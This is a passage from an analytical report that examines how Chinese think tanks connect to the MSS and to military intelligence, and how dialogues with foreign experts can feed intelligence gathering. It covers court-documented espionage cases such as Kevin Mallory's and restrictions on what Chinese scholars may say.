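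Joske bases his case mainly on the forum's personnel. He found that numerous MSS officers had served as its leaders and scholars. One was a vice-president, apparently Ding Kuisong (spelled "Ding Huisong" in the transcript of the interview with Lizzi Lee, *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West*). Joske describes him as a career MSS employee who told American diplomats that China would inevitably go through gradual democratic reform and would have to reckon with the Tiananmen killings. WikiLeaks later published the embassy cables that recorded these remarks. Ding apparently kept his post, which Joske takes as a sign that the ministry had approved what he said. That is plausible, but a well-connected official might also have kept his post for other reasons.

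The forum's best-known figure was Zheng Bijian, a former senior propaganda official whom Joske calls its figurehead. Zheng set out the theory of China's "peaceful rise" there. The forum had enough standing in the early 2000s that the American embassy quoted undercover officers working there as sources in dozens of cables.

Joske's account of the China International Culture Exchange Center goes back to the 1980s, when the financier George Soros set up a fund to support civil society in China and the MSS took it over through a Chinese partner organisation. *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (Ku, 2023), a review of Joske's book, describes the partner as a front under a senior MSS agent. Neither Ku nor Joske's interview with Lizzi Lee names the partner, but it was presumably the culture exchange centre. Joske told Lee that Soros himself has spoken openly about the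 takeover, so this case does not depend on Joske alone.

In The Brush Pass' *Alex Joske on China's Influence Operations Abroad*, Joske said the book relied almost entirely on open sources, which other researchers can check. The introduction to Lizzi Lee's interview also mentions interviews with defectors and intelligence officers, and classified Chinese documents. Joske began with the ministry's structure, officers and fronts and worked outwards, which made him less likely to suspect people merely for their Chinese contacts. Ku, an American law professor, called the research impressive and accepted the fronts as real. He disputed only how far they changed American policy, which is a separate question from who ran them. Still, the detailed identification of the forum's officers comes mostly from one researcher, and confirmation from a second would strengthen it.

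Joske also described a think tank that did not fit a single category. In 1993 it invited Bob Hawke, the former Australian prime minister, to China and set up a business with him. According to Joske, the think tank worked with the MSS, one of its senior members was an undercover vice minister, and military intelligence officers were heavily involved, so it seems that one front can serve more than one service.

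CICIR's security tie is less secret than the China Reform Forum's. *China Institute of Contemporary International Relations*, an undated profile by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that CICIR's analysts "do not hide their affiliations" with the MSS. Their guests could take that into account, while the Forum's guests thought they were meeting independent reformers.

### Institutes tied to military intelligence

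The army had its own intelligence service, the Second Department of the General Staff, which recruited agents abroad and controlled part of the military's satellite collection. Two think tanks that regularly meet foreigners have ties to it.

The China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS) dates from October 1979. Challenges Forum, a peacekeeping network, describes it as an adviser to the government, the military and businesses. The directory On Think Tanks lists it as a "national non-governmental academic group". Shambaugh called it entirely a military organ, affiliated with the Second Department. The label "non-governmental" probably reflects how the institute registered or describes itself, and this case shows that such labels are unreliable.

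The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS) appeared in June 1989. Its first brochure described it as independent, non-profit, approved by the central bank and registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Shambaugh found that it had strong ties to the Second Department from the start, and that many of its staff were active-duty colonels or senior colonels. Retired diplomats and civilians sat on its advisory council. Although it called itself a foundation, it did not appear to give grants. It sought research contracts from private companies and also worked for the army and the Foreign Ministry. Stanford and Harvard chose it as the Chinese partner for their joint project on preventive defence.

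The friendship association and the peace centre belong to another part of the military. Shambaugh linked the association to the intelligence bureau of the Liaison Department, under the General Political Department. The Liaison Department's work included breaking up enemy forces from within, winning over friendly ones and studying foreign militaries. This work was closer to political influence than to ordinary spying, although China Brief counts the department among the collectors of intelligence on Taiwan.

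Military institutes carry out intelligence work, exchanges and research, according to Gill and Mulvenon's *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* (2002), though a scholar from CIISS may do only research. Rank is a poor guide to which job someone does. According to China Brief's *Chinese Military Think Tanks* (2015), most of the experts whom Westerners take for PLA officers are academics who work for the military and may never have served on active duty. The active-duty colonels whom Shambaugh describes at CFISS were perhaps an exception, or the two accounts may count service differently.

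The evidence for the tie is good but old. Shambaugh's account describes the situation in late 2001, and the army replaced the General Staff Department with a Joint Staff Department in 2016. The new department's Intelligence Bureau took over the Second Department's work, and presumably its think tanks. None of these accounts describes a researcher from either institute recruiting an agent.

### University centres with retired officials

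Some dialogue partners are university centres where retired officers and diplomats work alongside academics. One is Tsinghua's CISS, which held the AI talks in Dubai. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was its founding head, and the retired PLA senior colonel Zhou Bo is a fellow. There is no known public evidence that the centre is under an intelligence service.

Having retired officials on staff is not evidence of a security-service tie. China Brief found that retired Chinese officials increasingly took advisory posts at think tanks, sometimes outside their old field. Li Zhaoxing, a former foreign minister, became head of the military-linked friendship association. Foreigners want to meet former officials for their contacts and their knowledge of how the government thinks. These former officials presumably also report to old colleagues, as retired American officials do after a trip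 to Beijing.

The table sets out the kinds of tie and the evidence for each institute.

| Kind of tie | Institute | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the MSS | CICIR | Xinhua publications from 1994 to 2013; a former official's account | Very strong to 2013, mostly secondary since |
| Probably a unit of the MSS, disputed | Institute of Taiwan Studies | Shambaugh on its owners and budget; Yang Mingjie's moves to and from CICIR | Fairly strong for a tie, weak for its being a numbered bureau |
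| MSS front | China Reform Forum | Joske's identification of MSS officers among its leaders | Fairly strong, but mostly one researcher's work |
| MSS front | China International Culture Exchange Center | Joske's research; the takeover of Soros's fund | Fairly strong |
| Genuine institute that officers use as cover | Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | Green's affidavit | Strong for cover, moderate for spotting |
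| Tie to military intelligence | CIISS and CFISS | Shambaugh on their links to the Second Department | Strong for 2001, presumed since |
| No documented service ownership | CISS at Tsinghua | Retired officials on its staff | No evidence of a service tie |

### Two errors

State ownership and internal reports are normal among Chinese institutes, so they don't show that an institute is an intelligence body. People often assume they do, and conclude that anyone who talks to a state institute is talking to the MSS. Anyone who followed this reasoning would have almost nobody left to invite.

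The error also spreads suspicion within large organisations. In about 2001, CASS had 31 research institutes and 3,200 full-time researchers, most of whom regarded their work as scholarship. A security tie at its Taiwan institute is not evidence that its historians or economists have one. The Shanghai State Security Bureau recruits graduates from the city's universities, and in 2015 a job notice for students with foreign languages accidentally circulated in public. Fudan University is not part of the MSS just because some of its graduates join.

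Ku recommends a substantial "MSS discount" on the reliability of most Chinese interlocutors. A discount is sensible for the China Reform Forum, whose officers claimed to hold liberal views in service of an operation. Applying it to everyone would discard useful information, because a CIIS scholar who repeats the Foreign Ministry's position is usually a good guide to that position, whatever the scholar thinks in private.

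But a university's name does not prove that a centre is independent. According to the note from the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, military intelligence officers used a centre for Asia-Pacific studies at a university in Guangdong as cover while handling agents, including the Taiwanese-American businessman Kuo Tai-shen. The note gives no source. China Brief also connects Kuo's recruitment to military intelligence and reports that he recruited two US Defense Department officials, but it does not mention the centre.

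The evidence is firmer on the University of International Relations, the training school for intelligence staff. Shambaugh writes that some of its trainees were meant to work undercover at Xinhua. Its name does not distinguish it from the international relations departments at Peking, Fudan and Renmin universities, which also date from 1964 and were meant to study different parts of the world.

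## How a conversation becomes intelligence

What a foreign participant says at a dialogue can reach the MSS without anyone breaking a law or a promise. When the host institute belongs to the ministry, its researchers only have to write up their notes. Someone may also draw out more than a guest meant to say, compile a file on the guest, or pass the guest's name to an officer who recruits agents. The public evidence for recruitment comes mostly from criminal cases, in which strangers or new acquaintances made the approach, not established dialogue partners.

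### From notes to an internal report

Delegations at a dialogue normally take notes, and afterwards someone turns them into a summary. This can happen quickly, as Shambaugh found when an institute had a typed account of a lecture he had given elsewhere the day before. A useful summary records each speaker's argument, where the speaker departed from the official line, what the visitors argued about among themselves, and which subjects they avoided.

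Suppose three former American officials disagree at a dialogue over whether Washington would treat a cyber attack on a power grid as an act of war. None of them reveals a secret, and each may have published on the subject. A Chinese analyst still learns that people close to policy consider the question open, and which arguments they found hard to answer. The scenario exercises in the CSIS–CICIR cyber dialogue produced this kind of information by design, and the American side could learn from them in the same way.

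The analyst can then compare the summary with official statements and the visitors' own publications. If the institute is inside the MSS, the ministry may also be able to check the summary against reports from secret sources. *Cheng Ming* claimed that the ministry did this with CICIR's extracts from the foreign press, and notes from a dialogue could be checked the same way. For example, an agent might report that Washington is about to change its policy on Taiwan. If five well-connected visitors show no sign of expecting a change, the analyst has a reason to doubt the agent, even though the visitors thought they had said nothing of interest.

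The result goes to officials as an internal report. These reports are not public, so outsiders can only guess how much of a dialogue session they include and how much weight officials give it.

In the affidavit against Kevin Mallory, Green wrote that the MSS and its regional bureaus seek information on political, economic and security policies that might affect China. Participants in dialogues discuss such policies openly. The ministry also wants biographical profiles of foreign politicians and intelligence officers, and information about foreign intelligence operations against China. Those subjects would not be on a dialogue's agenda, but some of the retired officials who attend know a good deal about them.

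### Elicitation, profiles and spotting

Elicitation is hard to tell apart from good conversation. A host may confide details of a quarrel inside a Chinese ministry and wait for the guest to offer something similar. Another may overstate the Pentagon's role in a decision, so that a former State Department official feels obliged to correct the claim. Questions that move from what a government thinks to how it works, such as who drafted a paper and which office objected, deserve more attention. But a political scientist writing a book would ask the same questions, so a single conversation rarely reveals the questioner's intent.

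Profiling can start from ordinary preparation. CICIR wrote biographies of foreign visitors for the leaders about to meet them, as foreign ministries everywhere do. Such biographies cover a person's career, opinions and influence. A recruiter also needs details such as whether the person once held a security clearance, has money trouble or resents a former employer, and some of these come up naturally over several years of meetings. There is no public evidence that CICIR's biographies went to recruiters, although the ministry could presumably obtain them from its own bureau.

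The next step is spotting potential sources. The FBI believed that staff of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (SASS) did this for the city's state security bureau, and Green called them "assessors" as well as spotters. An assessor judges whether a person has access to anything useful and might agree to provide it. Green also described "cut-outs" or "co-optees", people who are not professional officers but whom both the officer and the source trust. They may pose as academics, journalists, diplomats or business people, and they act as intermediaries between the officer and the source, which makes the operation harder to trace.

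An invitation to speak can also bring a target to intelligence officers. Peter Mattis, a specialist on Chinese intelligence, said in remarks quoted in The Daily Beast's *Revealed* that a Chinese think tank can invite a source or a person of interest to give a talk, after which the visitor meets local state security officers or the military. Green wrote that Chinese source operations tend to begin inside China, where the services prefer to meet their sources and will pay for the travel. A visitor to Beijing or Shanghai is therefore easier to approach than the same person at a dialogue in New York.

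The scholar who hosted the meeting is unlikely to be the one who recruits the guest. Before 2018 the MSS collected intelligence abroad through other bureaus, while CICIR did research. Recruiting would also be risky for an institute, because a guest who refused an approach from a CICIR researcher would probably report it at home, and the institute would find it harder to invite anyone else. If a supposed headhunter makes the approach months later, the guest may never connect it with the institute.

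### The Mallory case

The Mallory case is the best-documented example of a Chinese intelligence officer claiming to work for a think tank. Mallory spent 20 years in American intelligence, including time as a CIA case officer and at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and spoke fluent Mandarin. At the DIA he handled two secret sources whom the court called "the Johnsons". He left government service in 2012, when his Top Secret clearance ended, and worked from home as a consultant.

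The fullest account of what followed is appeals judge Niemeyer's opinion in *US v. Kevin Mallory* (2022). In February 2017 a man who presented himself as a Chinese business recruiter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn and offered leads on consulting work. Mallory had missed at least two mortgage payments and was interested. Niemeyer does not say whether the recruiter knew about the debts. The trial evidence included a photograph of the recruiter's business card, in the name of Richard Yang. According to court documents, the photograph was taken at Darren & Associates, a supposed search firm in Shanghai. The Daily Beast traced the firm's address to office space that rents by the hour and found no current or former employees on its LinkedIn page.

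The recruiter introduced Mallory to Michael Yang, who said he worked for SASS. They spoke by video on 21 February, and Mallory's notes show that Yang was interested in THAAD, an American missile defence system. Mallory flew to Shanghai on 10 March. He had asked Yang to have a phone ready for him in a sealed and initialled envelope inside a second envelope, an unusual request for a consultant. Soon after he arrived, he emailed Yang nine pages of unclassified "examples", including a list of military intelligence acronyms and a document with the CIA's seal. A former head of DIA operations said this fitted the behaviour of a potential agent who wants to show what he has access to.

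Mallory met Yang and a supervisor, "Mr. Ding", for several hours. He later told investigators that he realized during these meetings that they were intelligence officers seeking American secrets. According to Green, Mallory also told the FBI that the men had asked him for papers on American policy. He said he had written two short, unclassified ones from memory and open sources. He received $10,000 in March and $15,000 in April, which he described as his daily rate plus some expenses. He thought the men wanted him to find a government job with access to secrets, and said they had encouraged him to apply for one.

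Think tanks routinely ask one another for short papers on American policy, so such a request works well as a first assignment. It takes the writer little effort and gets him used to taking money and meeting deadlines. In this case the secrecy began almost at once, when Mallory returned to Shanghai in April and Yang gave him a Samsung phone set up to send encrypted messages and taught him how to use it.

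On 21 April customs officers in Chicago found $16,500 in Mallory's hand luggage, although he had declared that he was carrying no more than $10,000. He told them the phone was a present for his wife. A few days later he paid a clerk at a FedEx shop near his home to scan nine documents, 47 pages in all, and shred the originals. One was a handwritten index to the other eight. From 1 May he used the phone to send Yang the index and a paper about a proposed DIA operation involving the Johnsons. Yang pressed him for more, but Mallory wanted another payment first and wrote to him that "your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for".

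Mallory also met a CIA investigator on 12 May and FBI agents on 24 May, told them about the Chinese contacts, and offered to show them the phone. He said he had never used it to send secret documents. As he demonstrated it, messages he expected the phone to have deleted appeared on the screen. An FBI analyst later testified that the encrypted application had probably crashed and accidentally left a record, according to Kahn (2018) in *Accused Spy Kevin Mallory Goes to Trial*. The FBI arrested Mallory on 22 June and found a foil-wrapped memory card containing the documents in his bedroom closet.

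Mallory's lawyers said he had been trying, on behalf of the United States, to learn about the Chinese officers' operations. His defender, Geremy Kamens, told the jury that Mallory "knocked on the front door of the CIA", Courthouse News reported. The defence said that Mallory first contacted a former CIA colleague on 22 February, before he had travelled or taken any money. Mallory had told the FBI that it was in or around March, and he followed it up in April, after the customs search. An early call would support the claim that he meant to report the approach, but it would not explain why he lied about the documents, hid the card, or, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, asked his family from jail to look for it.

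The jury convicted him on all four counts in June 2018. The trial judge, T.S. Ellis, then acquitted him of delivering and attempting to deliver defence information, because prosecutors had not proved that his court was the right venue for those charges. The convictions for conspiracy and for lying to the FBI stood. Prosecutors asked for life and the defence for 10 years, according to AP (2019). Ellis sentenced him to 20 years in May 2019. The appeals court upheld the convictions in July 2022.

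At trial, Mallory's lawyers wanted to read public documents aloud to show that the information he had sent was no secret. The government objected that listeners could work out what the classified papers contained by matching the public documents to the case. Ellis let the jury read them silently, and the appeals court accepted this. An analyst who checks conference notes against other reports relies on the same effect, in which harmless items become informative when combined.

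### The academy and the hearsay objection

Prosecutors planned to call Kristen Gunness, a specialist on Chinese foreign and security policy, to testify that Chinese intelligence services use think tanks, including SASS, as cover for their officers. Mallory's lawyers asked Judge Ellis to exclude her, arguing that she had no direct knowledge of officers using the academy and could offer only hearsay, or what others had said outside court. ClearanceJobs, a news site for Americans with security clearances, reported the objection before the trial. It is unclear how Ellis ruled, and none of the three grounds of Mallory's appeal concerned her evidence.

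The objection has some merit. American courts allow experts to base an opinion on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably rely on it, but an expert may not simply pass on someone else's claim. The FBI's assessment of SASS has a similar weakness for outside readers, since the bureau has not published the reports behind it. The verdict did not settle the matter either, because the jury could decide whether Mallory conspired to send defence secrets to a foreign government without deciding whether the academy knew that Yang was using its name.

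Mallory's case also does not support the FBI's claim about spotters, because the supposed recruiter on LinkedIn, not an academy scholar, found him.

### Later cases

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, travelled to Beijing in 2015 and gave a presentation on politics in Southeast Asia. Afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, several people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks recruited him and offered him money. Yeo first worked on other Asian countries and then on the United States, where he acted as a spotter himself. Using a supposed consultancy as cover, he looked for people with access to non-public information, including soldiers and officials with high-level clearances. He paid some of them to write reports, which he said were for clients in Asia. He pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China, and in 2020 an American court sentenced him to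 14 months in prison.

In the most recent case, a woman who claimed to be from a Chinese think tank approached Alexander Csergo on LinkedIn in November 2021, according to Bolza and Wark in *Australian businessman a Chinese spy asset, jury finds*. Csergo was an Australian marketing executive running a business in Shanghai. He knew the woman as Evelyn and her male colleague as Ken. They met him in empty cafes, and he suspected that someone had cleared out the other customers. Between 2021 and 2023 he exchanged thousands of messages with them, took cash in envelopes, and wrote reports on subjects including critical minerals and AUKUS, Australia's nuclear submarine partnership with Britain and the United States. He returned to Australia in 2023 with what the court heard was a "shopping list" of further topics.

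Much of what Csergo supplied was plagiarised or fake, and he said that much of it was publicly available. The jury still convicted him of reckless foreign interference in March 2026. AP's *Australian jury convicts Sydney business consultant over deals with suspected Chinese spies* (2026) reported that the jury found he should have suspected that the pair worked for the MSS. In September a Sydney court sentenced him to three and a half years, with parole possible from October. He was the first person sentenced for that offence.

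Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence service, said the spies had wanted Csergo to target people in the intelligence community, the prime minister's office, the defence sector, the judiciary and think tanks, according to Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026). If Burgess is right, Ken and Evelyn may have valued Csergo more for the people he might meet than for what he wrote, so the poor quality of his reports may not have mattered much to them.

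Some approaches never lead to a prosecution. In 2017 the American journalist Nate Thayer received a message from "Frank Hu", who said he worked for a Shanghai policy analysis consultancy and was looking for ways to cooperate. Thayer concluded that Hu worked for the MSS. The Daily Beast could not find the company, which supports Thayer's conclusion but does not show which organisation sent the message.

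In all of these cases the recruiter claimed to work for a think tank or consultancy. None of the accounts shows that a real institute took part. Officers may prefer this claim because it explains why they would pay a foreigner for political analysis, and because a real Chinese institute might make the same request.

### Whether recruiters have used formal dialogues

No publicly known recruitment has been linked to a session of a formal Track 2 or Track 1.5 dialogue. Yeo's case is among the closest because it began with a presentation he gave in Beijing, but that presentation was not part of a dialogue between two delegations.

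Another close case is the German political scientist Klaus L., whom prosecutors charged in 2021. He had worked for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, which is close to Bavaria's governing party, and later ran his own think tank. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese intelligence recruited him in mid-2010 while he was lecturing at Tongji University in Shanghai. His handlers then allegedly debriefed him regularly and paid him, typically before state visits and major conferences, according to DW's *Germany charges man with spying for China*. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported that prosecutors had also charged his wife and that the couple's contacts came partly through his think tank. How the case ended is unclear, so these remain allegations. They describe a man whose reputation got him into conferences, where he gathered the information he supplied.

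The lack of an espionage case involving a dialogue offers limited reassurance. Kahn notes that espionage cases usually end in a plea deal, partly because intelligence agencies do not want to reveal sources and methods in court. Details of a first meeting can therefore stay secret. A scholar might also pick out a guest at a dialogue and have a stranger approach them online, and neither the guest nor a prosecutor may learn that the dialogue led to the approach.

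On the other hand, recruiters have little need of dialogues. LinkedIn lets them search for people with a particular career with almost no effort, and a recruiter who gets no answer can write to the next person. Dialogue participants are often senior, know one another and brief their own governments, so a clumsy approach to one of them could end a series that the institute values. The guests most at risk are probably those who, like Mallory, have had access to secrets and need money, and they would be at risk even if they never attended a dialogue.

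### Hacking

Chinese intelligence can also steal information that it would otherwise have to persuade a participant to share. Western think tanks hold drafts, private correspondence with officials and notes of their meetings, and usually protect them less well than a government department would. In July 2014 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had broken into several national security think tanks. On 18 June, the day Islamic State fighters attacked Iraq's largest oil refinery, the hackers had switched from targeting experts on Asia to targeting experts on Iraq and the Middle East. China had large oil investments in Iraq, so the switch would fit a government that wanted quick advice on the crisis.

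A break-in of this kind requires no visas, conference hotel or years of acquaintance, and it can produce thousands of messages that the writers never expected a Chinese reader to see. A participant who is discreet in Beijing but later emails colleagues a frank account of the meeting may have protected very little. But hackers cannot ask the writer a follow-up question or watch how a former official reacts to a proposal that nobody has yet written down. Intelligence services therefore have reason to use both hacking and meetings. They can use stolen emails to prepare questions for the next meeting, and participant lists to choose targets for false invitations.

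### Influence on visitors

Information also flows in the other direction. Green wrote that the MSS and its regional bureaus work to influence other countries' foreign policy as well as to learn about it. In a dialogue, influence usually means ordinary persuasion, which Western participants also attempt. A researcher from a Foreign Ministry institute who defends Beijing's position on Taiwan does so openly, so visitors can allow for it.

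The officer at the China Reform Forum who predicted democratic reform to American diplomats was useful because he concealed his role, and they took him for a liberal scholar saying more than he should. People tend to give a private remark more weight than a public statement, particularly when the remark seems risky for the speaker. A security service can exploit this by having an apparent dissenter say what it wants a foreign government to believe.

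The non-attribution rule can help such a message spread. A visitor who returns to Washington may write that "well-placed Chinese scholars" expect a softer line on some dispute, but cannot name them. Readers then cannot find out that the scholars all work for one ministry, or that two apparently separate sources were repeating the same instruction, so they have to judge the claim by the visitor's reputation.

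Here too, the host can use profiles compiled for intelligence to see which visitors write for newspapers, which brief officials, and what each already wants to believe. It is much harder to show that any of this changed a government's policy. Ku doubted that the ministry's fronts explained Washington's choices, because American leaders had their own reasons to expect that trade would make China more liberal.

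## How security ties affected what Chinese participants could say

The officers who ran the China Reform Forum talked to American diplomats about democratic reform and the Tiananmen killings, subjects that most Chinese scholars avoid with foreigners. Their work for the MSS seems to have given them more freedom to speak. But many people would expect a researcher at an intelligence service to be more guarded than a university professor, and visitors to CICIR had to judge whether their hosts were freer to speak or more guarded.

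### Two accounts of candour

On the first account, a security tie restricts what researchers can say. CICIR researchers work for a ministry that catches spies, their colleagues may report what they say, and they may know secrets that a professor does not. They have more to lose from a careless remark, so they keep to approved positions.

On the second account, a security tie lets participants say things that others could not safely say. China's leaders sometimes want to know how foreigners would react to an idea before any official proposes it. A researcher whom the leadership trusts can raise the idea safely, because superiors know why it came up. A university scholar who said the same thing might have to explain it to a Party committee.

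The two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a CICIR researcher and a Fudan professor sit in the same delegation, and an American asks about Chinese hacking. The researcher should stay closer to the official position than the professor if security ties restrict speech, and should be the one to depart from it if they allow franker speech. Testing this requires knowing who said what, but the Chatham House Rule forbids participants to reveal a speaker's affiliation, so most published accounts omit it.

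Participants who had permission to speak could still be dishonest. Joske told Kuo that while the Forum's officers posed as reformists, they were also running secret agents in the United States and trying to blackmail or corrupt some of the foreign scholars they met. An extract from his book, published on CrimeReads, describes undercover officers who claimed inside knowledge of where China was heading and offered to introduce selected foreigners to Party leaders.

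Both accounts can also be true of the same person, depending on the subject. A researcher might have permission to float an idea about crisis hotlines but not to discuss the ministry's own operations.

### The cyber dialogue of January 2017

The tenth round of the CSIS–CICIR cyber dialogue is one of the few meetings hosted by a subordinate institute that participants described in print soon afterwards. Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked at the Defense Department, and Amy Chang, who had worked in Congress, wrote about it in *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace* (2017) after 36 hours in Beijing. The Chinese side included the internet regulator, the foreign and defence ministries, the national computer emergency response team and a few independent researchers. The security services attended "via think tank links", which presumably refers to CICIR.

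The Chinese participants repeatedly said that it is nearly impossible to establish who carried out a cyber attack. They added that only the United States had the technology to do so, and that Washington should share it. The two Americans were surprised to hear this so often, because they thought governments and private companies could identify many attackers and only had to decide whether to name them.

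The repetition is only weak evidence that a security tie restricts speech. The MSS hacks foreign networks, so its staff had a reason to say that nobody can trace an attack, but so did the military and any diplomat who had to answer American accusations. A line that a whole delegation repeats is better evidence of coordination across the government than of anything particular to CICIR. Sulmeyer and Chang also thought that their colleagues believed the line. People who believe the official position are being candid when they repeat it, though a foreigner may not be able to tell.

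The Chinese participants were less disciplined about Russian interference in the 2016 American election. They did not endorse it, since China officially opposes meddling in other countries' affairs, and they rejected American sanctions as a response. But some gloated, telling the Americans in effect that the United States was finding out how its own behaviour felt to others. They also argued that the false news spread during the election justified China's internet controls.

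The remarks departed from the usual script mainly in tone, since China often accuses the United States of meddling abroad and the point about false news defended Chinese policy. Still, they do sound unscripted, and Sulmeyer and Chang thought the speakers could not resist making them. The participants revealed more when the Americans pressed them on how a country should respond to an attack. They had insisted on talks between the countries concerned or through international bodies, but under questioning they implicitly accepted that a state might respond alone and by non-diplomatic means, and that even China might do so if it had the ability.

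Nobody outside the room knows who made this concession, which could have come from a CICIR analyst, a diplomat or an independent researcher. Segal's 2017 account of the cyber dialogue does not identify speakers either. Sulmeyer and Chang also described confidentiality as a condition for candour and kept to the agreement. Careful participants who write about such meetings are most likely to omit remarks frank enough to endanger the speaker, so published accounts probably make the meetings look more scripted than they were.

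### Rules that apply to every institute

Chinese scholars face tight rules on foreign contact even at institutes with no security tie. In December 2019, Peking University's School of International Studies set out its procedure for conferences with foreign guests. Organisers had to register a plan in September of the year before the event. Six months ahead, they submitted the guest list, short biographies of the participants, the theme and the agenda. They could start preparing only after the Ministry of Education approved, and they had to file a summary within two months after the event. In principle, they needed to apply separately to invite serving foreign officials, military personnel or diplomats, or former political leaders.

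That last rule makes it hard for a university to host a Track 1.5 dialogue, but CICIR hosted American officials from several departments in 2011 and again in 2017. CICIR belongs to a different ministry and presumably gets its approvals elsewhere. Its security tie may have given it more freedom to hold such meetings, regardless of what its researchers could say at them.

Travel also needed permission. The school's travel procedure, issued the same month, required an invitation letter, five working days of public notice inside the school, and signatures from its administrative and Party heads. A professor invited to an event on 3–5 January could apply to be away only from 2 January to 6 or 7 January. This left little time for private meetings, where people might speak more freely than in a delegation.

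Jia Qingguo, a former dean of the same school and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the leadership, has complained publicly about these controls. In 2021 he told the conference that some institutes required two people's approval before an expert could meet a foreigner, and a detailed report afterwards, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*. Some barred experts from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year. Since the pandemic, experts had needed approval even for online seminars. In Jia (2021), *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories*, he added that the authorities had moved decisions to higher levels and extended them to more scholars. His account is useful because he was criticising the system from within, and it agrees with what Americans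 reported.

Jia returned to the subject in a March 2024 proposal, which Wang translated in *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control*. He explained that managers get no praise for approving hundreds of successful exchanges but are blamed for a single incident, so their safest course is to approve few or none. He proposed that only the minority of experts who hold leading posts and often handle confidential information should still need strict approval. The others would notify their institutes. Under his plan, many CICIR researchers would probably remain under strict control while university scholars gained freedom. His proposal also implies that the existing rules did not distinguish enough between the two groups.

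The MSS also helps supervise exchanges. In April 2021 it issued regulations on preventing espionage, which Xinhua's *China releases counter-espionage regulations* (2021) presented as a response to growing foreign infiltration. The full Chinese text requires every organisation to report suspicious cases to the state security authorities. It also directs those authorities to have universities and research institutes brief staff before exchanges abroad and interview them when they return, but does not specify the questions. A professor with no intelligence links may therefore have to answer questions at home about a dialogue in New York, much as a CICIR researcher would.

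The legislature revised the main espionage law in April 2023. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers state secrets, intelligence and "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Someone who supplies such material to a foreign institution can commit espionage even if that institution is not a spy agency. Citizens must report espionage they discover and answer investigators truthfully. Article 33 lets the MSS stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it thinks the person may harm national security once abroad.

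A scholar preparing for a Track 2 dialogue on semiconductors could reasonably wonder whether an unpublished industry survey is material "related to national interests". According to Zhou's *Confusion over China's spy laws could be deterring foreign students*, Jia wrote in 2024 that the government had caused confusion by not yet issuing detailed rules for the new laws on foreign matters. Han's *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges* reports that American officials said the same year that the MSS had linked academic exchanges to foreign espionage and discouraged Chinese academics from taking part.

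Vague rules may restrict people without a security tie more than people with one. CICIR's managers can ask the ministry that enforces the law what is safe to discuss, while a university department has to guess. But the law also requires organisations that the authorities consider vulnerable to espionage to supervise their staff more closely, including for a time after staff leave. CICIR would be an obvious candidate for the list of such organisations, though the list is not public.

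### Were CICIR's researchers more candid than others?

The Hoover Institution chapter *Think Tanks* gives the best evidence from a group of participants. It is based on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 think tanks in Washington and New York, about half of whom had served in government. They reported that Chinese participants had become less candid and more uniform. One analyst had given up Track 2 meetings because he heard little beyond what he called the "Xi Catechism", even in private. Another had moved a programme for younger strategists out of China because of the political atmosphere.

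The interviewees blamed the decline in candour on fear of political trouble at home and new restrictions under Xi Jinping. They described Chinese participants as afraid to say the wrong thing in front of their peers. The chapter mentions CICIR's links to the MSS, but it does not compare the openness of CICIR researchers with that of researchers at the Foreign Ministry's institute or the universities. With 17 interviewees and no such comparison, the chapter is evidence of a general decline in candour but does not establish whether security ties had an effect.

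The fear of peers suggests that security ties can affect what participants without such ties say. A professor in a delegation with MSS researchers may speak more cautiously because they are there. A comparison of individuals would miss this effect if everyone in the room sounded equally guarded.

*Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a May 2024 study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, also finds that politics has pushed Chinese think tanks closer to the official line. It reviews Chinese policy documents, profiles four think tanks (CICIR is not among them) and examines what prominent Chinese experts tell foreign audiences. MERICS offers only "anecdotal evidence" that think tank experts hold back in meetings, and it accepts that closed-door exchanges are hard to assess objectively. The study's evidence is therefore much stronger on rules and public statements than on private conversations,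 where experts may not follow the rules that tell them to promote official messages.

MERICS also suggests that think tanks inside the government may debate openly and critically among themselves but keep that debate from outsiders. CICIR's leaked 2020 report on hostility to China would fit this pattern. In that case, the security tie would give researchers more freedom to be frank in writing to China's leaders than in talking with foreigners.

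MERICS offers three explanations for a Chinese expert departing from the official line. The expert may be brave, the authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful, or they may have arranged it. MERICS thinks a statement aimed at foreigners is more likely to be a deliberate message. It discusses two university scholars who wrote about the war in Ukraine. Zhou Bo, the retired colonel at Tsinghua, argued in English-language newspapers that China was restraining Russia. Feng Yujun of Fudan University criticised the invasion itself, including in Chinese, and urged Beijing to keep its distance from Moscow. By that test, Feng's criticism is less likely to have been arranged. His case also weakens the claim that only trusted insiders can take unusual positions, although a scholar's reputation may offer some protection.

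The most detailed recent account by a CICIR researcher is Liu Chong's account of a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear weapons that resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Liu, who heads CICIR's institute of international security studies, took part in the dialogue and described it that September in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs*. The newsletter Sinification translated the article as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu wrote that earlier points of agreement were weakening and that the two sides increasingly disagreed about basic facts.

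The main dispute was over "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Liu reported that an American scholar would accept China being able to strike back with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. Chinese scholars replied that if Washington could not accept a strong Chinese deterrent, it might be planning to strike first or to threaten China during a crisis. They thought a larger Chinese force would make both sides safer because an American first strike would be less tempting.

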